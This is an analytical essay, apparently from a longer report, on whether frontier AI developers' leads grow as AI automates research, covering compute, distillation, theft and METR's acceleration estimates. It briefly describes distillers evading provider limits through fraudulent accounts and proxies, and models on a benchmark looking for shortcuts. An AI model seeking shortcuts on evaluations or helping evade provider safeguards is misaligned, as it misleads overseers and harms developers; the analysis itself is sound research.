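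Chinese chip production is unlikely to make up the difference soon. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China on paper, partly because official Nvidia exports paused. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points out that US controls on chipmaking equipment make large-scale production more expensive. Anthropic argues that tighter controls, together with measures against distillation and faster adoption of AI, could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

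### Whether unequal compute would split the field

So far, compute has been a poor guide to who is ahead. In late summer 2026, Anthropic was tied for the lead despite having less compute than Google, which was about six months behind. Meta had nearly as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, but its best model scored slightly below those of Moonshot and Alibaba.

Chinese developers have also stayed closer to the leader than their compute would suggest. A developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally good methods should be about 15 ECI points behind. In early September, the best Chinese model was only five to nine points behind, the gap expected from a two- to fourfold compute disadvantage. Distillation may explain much of this, since *Keeping up with the GPTs* guesses that it makes a tenfold compute disadvantage several times smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

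That closeness may not last once AI research is fully automated, because a tenfold difference in compute would then affect research labour as well as experiments. According to the same essay, automation will probably matter much more within a few years, and it could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

Full automation might therefore change which companies are close to each other. Google had about as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. Once its models were good enough to do the research, Google could run about as many AI researchers as OpenAI, and little would cause its time lag to grow. Moonshot was level with Google in late summer but would have far fewer chips to run AI researchers on. Unless it could keep copying quickly, it would fall behind Google as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

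## How rivals catch up, and what changes when AI does the research

Followers have so far partly made up for having fewer chips by copying the leader. They rebuild an advance from public information, hire people who know how it works, train on the outputs of the leader's model, use that model as a research assistant, or steal. Automated research would speed up some of these methods and could block others.

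### Rebuilding an advance

In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than any earlier program. Outsiders knew its general design, but not the details or how DeepMind had trained it. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team still came close to reproducing it within seven months. The team's program scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and may have taken half as much computing to train.

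Reasoning models spread faster. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and several other companies followed within months. Epoch AI's figures suggest that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025, so if the rumour is true, most of its delay came after it understood the idea.

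An announcement helps rivals even without technical details, because once one company has shown that something works, the others know the effort is worth making.

Epoch AI doubts that this kind of copying could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. A company that understood a new model's methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train its own. Finding out what works also takes experiments, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for those than for their final training runs. The leaders also copy ideas from papers that smaller developers publish, so shared ideas don't reliably favour whoever is behind.

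With enough chips, automated researchers could follow up every hint about a rival's method and test many reconstructions at once. This would shorten the time needed to work out the method more than it would shorten the training run that follows. But they might also have fewer clues. The idea behind o1 was large and visible from outside, whereas most of the compute multipliers Amodei described are small. Four improvements of 1.2x together give about the same gain as a single one of 2x, but a rival would have to find all four. If automated research mostly produced small, unpublished improvements, reconstructing them could get harder even with better tools.

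### People who change employers

A researcher who knows which of ten approaches worked can save a new employer nine failed experiments. Epoch AI mentions researchers moving from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, and others moving from smaller organisations to larger ones, but nobody seems to have measured how much knowledge companies gain this way. Recruiting someone who knows an idea usually takes months, far longer than the minutes it takes to tell a colleague about it.

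Automation wouldn't make recruiting much faster. At ten times today's pace of progress, someone who took three months to change jobs would arrive with knowledge two and a half years out of date by today's standards. That person might also know less to begin with. Toner and colleagues expect that as AI does more of the research, people will be able to follow fewer results and will have less time for review.

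Former employees would still know how their old company organised its AI researchers, what it let them decide and how it checked their work. That knowledge probably goes out of date more slowly than any particular discovery. A rival that had only just automated its research might badly need it.

### Training on the leader's answers

A rival can distill a leader's model using only the model's answers, without any explanation from the leader. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI previewed o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers, translating them and building 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports this case from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Chinese companies have since written software to automate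 the process.

Distillation can require little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude, by Epoch AI's estimate. The results depend on the size of the student model. R1 scored 72% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62% and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%.

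The amount of compute that distillation saves is less certain. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI found that distilled models needed several times less compute for their initial training than ordinary models with the same score. On a set of mathematics problems, they needed at least a hundred times less, which suggests that distillation can raise particular scores much more than general ability. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size across several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of how it was trained. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed across a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

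A tenfold compute disadvantage lowers a model's score by 15 ECI points. If "several-fold" means three to five times, distillation would recover 7 to 10 of those points and leave a gap of 5 to 8. The gap between the best Chinese and American models in early September is consistent with this, but chips rented abroad and good research could also explain it.

American companies and officials think distillation matters a great deal. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare.

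On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists the models each company allegedly used. The agencies accused DeepSeek of running distillation campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, and Z.AI of collecting billions of tokens of output from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. They called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not accuse Beijing of directing them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests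 for comment.

The advisory is good evidence that distillation was widespread, but weaker evidence of how much it helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nobody outside those companies can tell how much each factor contributed.

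Automation would do little to help with collecting answers, since software already does that. It could help more with what distillation leaves out. Epoch AI points out that strong reasoning also requires large-scale trial and error, and developers have to build practice tasks for it. An employee of a frontier company told Toner and colleagues that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand sets of such tasks, far more than he could have made alone. A follower with capable AI could do the same. But the follower would still depend on the leader for new material, as the Shanghai researchers warned, and would get none from a model the leader didn't offer to outsiders.

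### Using the leader's model to do the research

A follower can also use the leader's model for its own AI research. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy essay that argues for a commanding democratic lead, accuses Chinese developers of doing this with American models as well as distilling them. This is the fastest way to catch up, since a follower can start on the day the model goes on sale. So far rented models have mostly sped up human teams, but if models could do the research themselves, a follower could rent a research workforce from the leader.

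Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the estimates of r and σ described earlier, used this possibility to question claims like Amodei's that self-improving AI would secure a lasting lead. Suppose OpenAI's GPT-6 builds GPT-7, and GPT-7 builds GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 and take the lead without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

The argument better explains how a follower could catch up than how it could take the lead. OpenAI would have GPT-8 too, and would probably have used it internally for weeks before selling it. OpenAI would also have the trained model, the code and the records of every failed experiment, while the follower could only send requests to the model. To build GPT-9, the follower would first have to bring its own weaker model up to GPT-8's level. GPT-8 might be able to find a way to do that, but it wouldn't necessarily contain information about how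 OpenAI had trained it. The follower would therefore need something else to take the lead, such as more chips or better use of the money saved.

Catching up would still matter a lot once AI does the research. A time lead stays constant only if each developer's pace depends on its own capability. If a follower could rent the leader's best model, its pace would depend partly on the leader's capability, so both would speed up at nearly the same time and the time lead would shrink. Renting a model also means renting the chips it runs on, which would ease the follower's shortage of research labour, but the follower would still need its own chips for experiments.

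### Whether the leader can refuse

Whitfill doubted that OpenAI could stop GPT-8 from helping competitors, either legally or technically. The usual replies are that a leading developer could keep its best model to itself, limit outsiders' use of it, or sell its output instead of access.

A company that withholds its own model can't stop a close rival from selling an equivalent. Anthropic has already tried holding a model back. It released Mythos to the public on 9 June, three and a half months after its employees began using a version of it, according to *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026). But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had reached about the same estimated level in April, so followers waited only two months for something as good.

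Withholding a model also costs money. Second Thoughts describes coding agents as an enormous source of revenue and the tool behind the acceleration of AI research, so the product that would help rivals most is also one of the most valuable to sell. Epoch AI says AI companies aren't yet profitable because of research costs. If Anthropic stopped selling its best coding model while OpenAI kept selling an equally good one, Anthropic would lose customers, but followers would lose very little.

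The trade-off changes once one company is far ahead. A leader 20 points above its nearest rival could sell a model 10 points below its best and still have the best product on the market. The leader therefore loses less by holding back its best model as the gap widens, and holding back widens the gap further because followers can learn only from the weaker model. When two leaders are about level, as in late summer 2026, neither could hold back that much and still have the best product.

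Usage limits would do much more to stop a rival from running its research on a leader's model than to stop it from distilling that model. At the rate Chan and colleagues use, a million AI researchers would produce 500 billion tokens a day. A leader could easily notice a customer buying that much, and would want the chips for its own research anyway. Distilling R1 took only about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of that workforce's daily output. A cap strict enough to prevent distillation would inconvenience many ordinary customers, especially since a distiller can split its requests across thousands of accounts.

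The third reply is to sell finished products, such as a drug or a piece of software, or narrow models that can't do AI research. These would reveal much less about the leader's methods. But a company that didn't sell access to a general model would have to decide what to make in every industry, and it would lose customers who want a model for their own tasks. Narrowing a coding model is especially hard because research engineers write the same kinds of code as other programmers.

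Contracts already forbid some of this. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with exceptions, and that Anthropic doesn't allow customers to train competing systems without permission. Such terms are probably easier to enforce between American companies, which can sue one another, than against a foreign company using false names. According to The Next Web, the US agencies described resellers that remove identifying information, proxy services that get round geographic restrictions, and systems that automatically switch routes when a provider blocks one. Distillation isn't illegal. Just Security says the companies' own technical defences are insufficient and calls for sanctions, while Lawfare doubts that the US government's plan will frighten Chinese developers.

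The agencies also suggested that providers give suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. This could work better against automated research than against distillation today. A follower that relied on the leader's model to design its experiments would have to check all the advice, and checking might take as long as doing the work. But a provider that wrongly suspected an honest customer would be selling that customer bad answers.

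Anthropic estimates that cutting off China's illicit access to both chips and models could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, up from the recent six to nine. Anthropic is an interested party, and its estimate doesn't separate the effect of chips from that of model access.

### Theft

Withholding a model makes it more attractive to thieves and doesn't protect it from them. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A thief who copies a trained model can run it as soon as enough chips are available, while one who steals research notes still has to train a model.

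Too few cases are public to calculate a typical delay. Transferring the files might take hours or days, but getting access to them could take years. AI could shorten that part. Anthropic says Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. Defenders can use it too. With access to the model, Firefox's makers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The leader would have the better model for defence, but an attacker has to succeed only once.

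A successful theft would reset the time lead to the age of the stolen copy. Suppose progress is ten times as fast as today and a follower is three months behind, a gap of 37.5 points. If the follower steals a week-old model that can take over its research, and the two companies have equal chips, the gap drops to about three points. A follower with far fewer chips would narrow the gap just as quickly but then begin to fall behind again.

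### Copying speed and research speed

Suppose a follower does no research of its own and reproduces each of the leader's advances three months later. If the leader's research becomes ten times as fast and copying still takes three months, the gap grows from 3.75 ECI points to 37.5. The same would happen with any constant three-month lead.

If the follower automates its copying, the result depends on which part of the three months it can shorten. In this example, an advance takes 30 days to become visible outside the leading company, and the follower then takes 30 days to work out the method and 31 days to train a model with it.

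| Leader's pace | What happens to copying | Copying delay | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | Nothing | 91 days | 3.75 |
| Ten times today's | Nothing | 91 days | 37.5 |
| Ten times today's | Working out the method takes 3 days | 64 days | 26 |
| Ten times today's | Training also takes 3 days | 36 days | 15 |
| Ten times today's | Advances also become visible in 3 days | 9 days | 3.75 |

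Better AI could help the follower with the method and perhaps with training, but it can't make the leader release a model sooner. Once the follower has automated its own part of the work, it spends 30 of the remaining 36 days waiting for something to copy. If the leader kept each advance private for three and a half months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the gap would be about 46 points, however good the follower's automated researchers were.

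Real followers also do research of their own. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a study of whether rival countries could agree to pause AI development, uses a simple equation for a follower that does both:

follower's speed = its own research + δ × gap

Here δ (delta) is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. The gap stops changing when the two developers move at the same speed, which gives

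steady gap = (leader's speed − follower's own research speed) / δ

If research becomes ten times as fast at both companies, the numerator of this fraction grows tenfold, and so does the gap unless δ also rises. If copying speeds up by the same factor, the capability gap stays the same and the time lead shrinks to a tenth, much as in Kokotajlo's case of projects that share most of their ideas.

Gan sets δ at 10.6% a month. With that value, a follower that stays five points behind a leader moving at today's pace gets about two-fifths of its progress from copying. If research then became ten times as fast at both companies and copying didn't speed up, the gap would grow towards 50 points, reaching about 26 after six months and 37 after a year.

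The equation also limits the time lead. A follower with no research of its own would settle 1/δ months behind, a little over nine months here, no matter how fast the leader moved. Copying would therefore keep the follower from falling years behind, but the capability gap could still be enormous. This assumes the follower can copy the same share of any gap. A company 50 points behind might not understand what the leader was doing, or might lack the chips to use it.

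Copying also gets less useful as a follower catches up, because there is less left to copy. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. The follower could pass the leader only through its own research.

Gan chose the 10.6% to fit the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, both taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In the same calibration, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. In a simpler version with constant speeds, that share is 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag. Nobody has measured δ directly, and a forecast of the gap after automation depends on how δ would change.

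### Whether trailing companies try harder

Economists have another reason to expect close races. In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum showed that a company with the best product can have less reason to innovate than its challengers. When the leader releases a better product, it mostly replaces its own sales, whereas a challenger that does so wins new customers. The result applies when nobody knows when the next innovation will come and whoever makes it can take most of the market.

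In a 1997 paper, Josh Lerner found this pattern in the disk drive industry. The company whose drives packed data most densely had a commercial advantage, and the companies behind it tended to innovate more than the leader.

Parts of this fit AI well. Nobody can predict exactly when a research idea will work, and customers can switch quickly to a better model. But a leader in AI can't rely on its existing product, because it may lose first place within weeks. OpenAI kept beating its own records while it led, which suggests it still had a strong reason to innovate.

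*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) tests whether AI developers improve most where they are furthest behind. It uses ratings from LM Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, in eight categories including coding, mathematics and creative writing. For every extra 10 points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next release gained 4.8 more points in that category. Larger deficits went with larger gains for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to test. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth fell by 66%.

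These results show catching up, but they don't show that trailing companies try harder. Copying would produce the same pattern, because it is easier to improve at something when a rival has shown how to do it. The main comparison is between one developer's stronger and weaker categories, so it doesn't show whether followers innovate more overall. Ratings based on users' preferences could also converge if users stopped noticing the differences between very good answers.

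The theory behind the study gives less reason to expect developers to stay close once AI research is automated. Raman and colleagues prove that developers converge if further investment brings ever smaller gains and those behind put enough of their effort into closing their gaps. Returns might not diminish in this way in a software intelligence explosion, where each improvement makes the next one come faster.

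Automation could remove another advantage that challengers have in Reinganum's model, where selling the best product doesn't make a company better at inventing the next one. An AI company's best product would also be its research workforce, so the leader could innovate faster than a challenger, even one with a stronger motive. In other models of technology races, companies that are far behind give up. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese developers could compete by making models cheaper instead of more capable, and a follower that did so would no longer be trying to close the gap.

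## What has happened to the gaps as AI has taken on more of the research

In early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why the company with the best coding model had no lasting advantage if AI was really speeding up AI research. Patel saw Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "shifting around the podium every few months". Amodei answered that the advantage existed but had been too small to show. He guessed that coding models now made the work 15 to 20% faster overall. Six months earlier, he said, the speedup had been perhaps 5%, which "doesn't register".

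Amodei expected the advantage to snowball, to 25% and then 40%, as Anthropic removed the remaining obstacles. He also admitted that Anthropic couldn't fully stop other AI companies from using its models internally. That would help explain why rivals had stayed close, but it counts against his forecast, because a speed-up that rivals share doesn't lengthen anyone's lead.

### What a small speed-up does to a lead

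Suppose two companies each improve by 15 ECI points a year, and one is two months, or 2.5 points, ahead of the other. The table shows where they would stand a year after AI began to speed up research.

| Speed-up | Only the leader has it | Both have it from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3 points, 2.6 months | 2.5 points, 1.9 months |
| 15% | 4.8 points, 3.8 months | 2.5 points, 1.7 months |
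| 20% | 5.5 points, 4.4 months | 2.5 points, 1.7 months |
| 100% | 17.5 points, 14 months | 2.5 points, 1 month |

If each company speeds up only when its own models get good enough, the leader stays two months ahead and the gap in points grows in proportion to the pace of progress. A 20% speed-up would widen the gap to 3 points.

Outsiders would have struggled to see most of these changes. The 90% interval on Claude Fable 5's ECI score is seven points wide, whereas a 20% speed-up that only the leader had would widen the gap by three points in a year, and a 5% speed-up would widen it by less than one point. Rivals have AI tools too, and if the leader's tools made it 20% faster and the follower's made it 5% faster, the gap would widen by a little over two points a year. So if Amodei's percentages were about right, the standings of the top three developers would have looked much the same in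 early 2026 whether or not being ahead helps a developer pull further ahead.

A company that alone worked twice as fast would be much easier to spot. It would gain 15 points in a year.

### How much of the research AI does

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see its models. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

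Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to infer from the eightfold figure how much research has sped up. If the other parts of the job were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise code output only so far. Someone who spent half the day on code could at most double their code output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the other parts have sped up as well, or that engineers now write a lot of code that wasn't worth writing before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Someone who replied to Kwa described the second possibility from experience, saying that a team could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

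Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR (2026) had found an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the general difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Patel raised a similar objection with Amodei, citing a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to spend time on tools that only felt useful.

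Claude's abilities also vary a lot between kinds of research work. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Choosing what to try next is harder for Claude. Anthropic asked Claude to suggest a better next step for 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But for 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

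In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a regular index of automation. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude was at least an equal collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

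To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into several hundred categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. If Claude tends to overrate its own part in the work, the index would be too high, but the rise since February would be less affected, provided the bias stayed the same.

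Results are more modest on an outside test, RSI Bench (short for recursive self-improvement). It consists of 45 research tasks, written with the help of about 60 AI researchers, in areas from choosing training data to designing new model architectures. Each task starts from a working solution, and the AI has up to 12 hours on one H100 chip, or the equivalent, to improve on it. The score is how far the AI gets from the starting solution to a perfect result, as a percentage. For example, if the starting solution solves 11% of problems and the AI reaches 74%, it has gained 63 of a possible 89 points, for a score of 71%.

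Yi and Gosai (2026) report in *Introducing RSI Bench* that the best of 13 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%. On pretraining tasks, which concern the long first stage of training, no model averaged more than 6.2%. The models often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived.

That seems right for full automation, but the 29.7% is hard to interpret because a perfect result is often impossible. Without scores for human researchers under the same limits, nobody can tell whether covering 30% of the distance is poor or excellent. Twelve chip-hours is also very little for pretraining research, where many effects appear only in large runs.

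### How much faster the research goes

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised METR. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment, and that other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

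The main measurement is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more. A simpler possibility is that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals, in which case it would gain seven or eight ECI points a year on them if the difference lasts.

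Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, a leading developer can already keep useful knowledge about automating research from its competitors.

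Anthropic had been more cautious in public, describing the speed-up in its August risk report as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

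All these figures are far above the 15 to 20% that Amodei gave in early 2026. He was describing the effect of coding models on the whole research process, while METR was comparing the growth of test scores in two periods, so the figures needn't match. But Amodei had changed his mind by September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) begins its argument for slowing down with the claim that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building AI.

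OpenAI seems to have sped up too. In November it published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen (in this case, OpenAI's own code). METR calculated from the record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times faster in general, and the best ECI score rose at only about twice its usual pace that autumn.

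Surprisingly, pretraining shows a large acceleration at OpenAI even though models do worst at it on RSI Bench. Perhaps people at OpenAI still come up with the ideas, and AI lets them try many more. Perhaps the 12-hour limit hides what AI can do with a large company's chips. If people still supply the ideas, much of the acceleration could spread in the usual way, when those people change jobs.

### What each view predicts

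If being ahead helps a company get further ahead, a company that takes the lead should keep it longer as AI does more of the research. The ranking of companies should also increasingly match the quality of their research tools, and companies with worse tools should fall steadily further behind. If companies stay close together, the lead should keep passing from one to another, and followers should speed up within months of the leader.

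These predictions are easiest to tell apart when one company has much better tools than another for a long time, which has rarely happened among the leading companies.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic was the developer most likely to build a growing lead by using better AI tools to speed up its research. Second Thoughts reports that in late 2025 and early 2026 almost all insiders agreed the company had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, with Claude Code the almost undisputed leader among coding agents. From late February its staff also had Mythos Preview, which was probably better than every public model. By June Anthropic led the ECI, so the company with the best tools has so far also ranked first.

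OpenAI retook the lead in early September, after about three months. Its earlier leads had each lasted six or seven months, so the lead changed hands faster as automation advanced. Even in the spring, many people considered GPT-5.5 as good as Anthropic's public model at the time, and many insiders were returning to OpenAI's tools for coding and research.

If Anthropic had worked at 1.9 times its old pace from October 2025, as METR estimates, while OpenAI stayed at its old pace, Anthropic would have gained roughly 12 ECI points on OpenAI by September 2026. That would have put it clearly ahead, even from a start several points behind. Instead, its newest model was two points behind OpenAI's. Either OpenAI had accelerated by a similar amount, as its pretraining record suggests, or Anthropic's acceleration was smaller than METR's main estimate.

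Anthropic's advantage in tools also didn't last long enough to matter much. GPT-5.5 Pro reached about the estimated level of Mythos Preview two months after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos. If Mythos had made Anthropic's research 20% faster than OpenAI's for those two months, Anthropic would have gained half an ECI point, or about 12 days of progress. If it had made the research twice as fast, the gain would have been two and a half points. At today's pace, a company's lead would grow noticeably only if its best research model stayed ahead for much longer or sped up its research far more.

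By December the two companies had similar tools again. On RSI Bench, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 27.4%, just over two points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither view predicts a large gap between companies whose AI is about equally good at research, so their closeness is little evidence of what would happen if one got well ahead.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google is the best evidence for the snowball effect. It briefly led the ECI in autumn 2025, but by the following August its best public model was five to six months behind. Its tools were also worse. In an informal survey cited by Second Thoughts, fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Gemini for coding, though the audience may have leaned towards Anthropic. Engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Claude to Google's own tools, and several reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them switch.

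Google fell about five points behind in roughly nine months, during which a company at the old pace would gain about 11. To open that gap, the leader's research would have had to speed up more than Google's, by about half the old pace. The speedups Amodei gave in early 2026 are too small, since even 20% for the leader and 5% for Google would account for less than two points. A doubling of research speed at the leading companies would be more than enough. The snowball could therefore explain Google's fall, but only if research sped up a great deal soon after the interview.

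Second Thoughts offers an explanation that doesn't depend on automated research. OpenAI and Anthropic had outperformed the other companies for several years before AI tools were good enough to affect research much. Early success brought them investment, customers and talented staff, which brought more success. Google, by contrast, seemed to be slowed by its many existing products. This kind of feedback would also separate two leaders from everyone else, and a chart of ECI scores isn't enough to distinguish its effect from that of automated research.

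Meta and xAI fit the snowball pattern less well. In spring 2026, Second Thoughts saw no obvious reason to believe Meta would ever produce a leading general model, and described xAI as an unimportant player that was losing key staff. Yet by August both companies' best models were within two ECI points of Google's, even though Google had invented much of the technology and neither Meta nor xAI had the best research tools or stable teams.

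The five best models on RSI Bench all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. If those two companies stay ahead, the next year will be a better test than the last one of whether gaps widen as AI does more of the research, because other developers will have been doing research with weaker AI for longer.

### Chinese developers

For two years, Chinese developers have taken six to nine months to pass the best US models, and there is no sign yet that automation has changed this. Second Thoughts suggested in the spring that Chinese developers might be falling further behind. The gap in points was at its widest then, but it has since narrowed and grown again.

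A steady lag could mean that Chinese developers are speeding up along with the leaders. Second Thoughts argues that much of their progress comes from following US models, either by distilling them or by working on what those models have shown is possible. If so, part of the US acceleration passes to China automatically, after a delay.

The latest evidence is also incomplete, because nobody can measure how long Chinese developers will take to match the US models of autumn 2026 until they have done it. If much faster research produced those models, a longer lag would first become visible in the spring or summer of 2027.

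### What else was changing

A shortage of chips may have hidden a snowball effect at Anthropic. The company had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, and by spring its services were failing often. Second Thoughts reports that attempts to save capacity accidentally made Claude Code worse at least three times, once for more than a month. A company with better research tools but too few chips might at best keep pace with its rivals. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic.

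The companies also adopted coding agents at nearly the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic built their own, and some of Google's engineers used Anthropic's Claude. So although 2026 was a good test of whether AI can speed up research, it offers little evidence about what happens when only one company has AI that can do this.

Release dates add further noise to the measured gaps. If AI progress had begun to speed itself up inside one company in the last few months, that company's public models might not show it yet.

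### Slowing down on purpose

Anthropic has also begun to slow itself down, which will make future evidence harder to interpret. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, the company's chief executive writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and he announces several new measures (Amodei, 2026).

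Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, it also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

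During a wait of this kind, staff continue their research with the previous model, so the progress lost depends on how much better the new one is. A 14-day wait loses a little over a day of progress if the new model makes research 10% faster, and a week if it makes research twice as fast. Waiting therefore loses little progress now, but would lose much more under the same conditions that could produce a snowball.

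Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effects of two delays. If a company kept to the 14-day wait throughout the transition, it would reach full automation of AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later than otherwise. The six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research would continue, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

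At 15 points a year, the two-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in September was equal to about seven weeks of progress, so two weeks is a substantial part of such a lead. If research were ten times as fast, two weeks of progress would be almost six points. The pretraining delay could also distort the published gap. If a model comes out six weeks late, its developer looks nearly two points worse for those six weeks, even if the research behind the model has lost only a few days.

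Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait longer. Under the proposal, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the period. In Lifland's model, this would delay full automation by about two months, on the generous assumption that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. If the rule bound all the US companies equally, it would do little to change their order. It could also make the gaps between them less likely to grow explosively, by setting a minimum time between generations of automated researchers.

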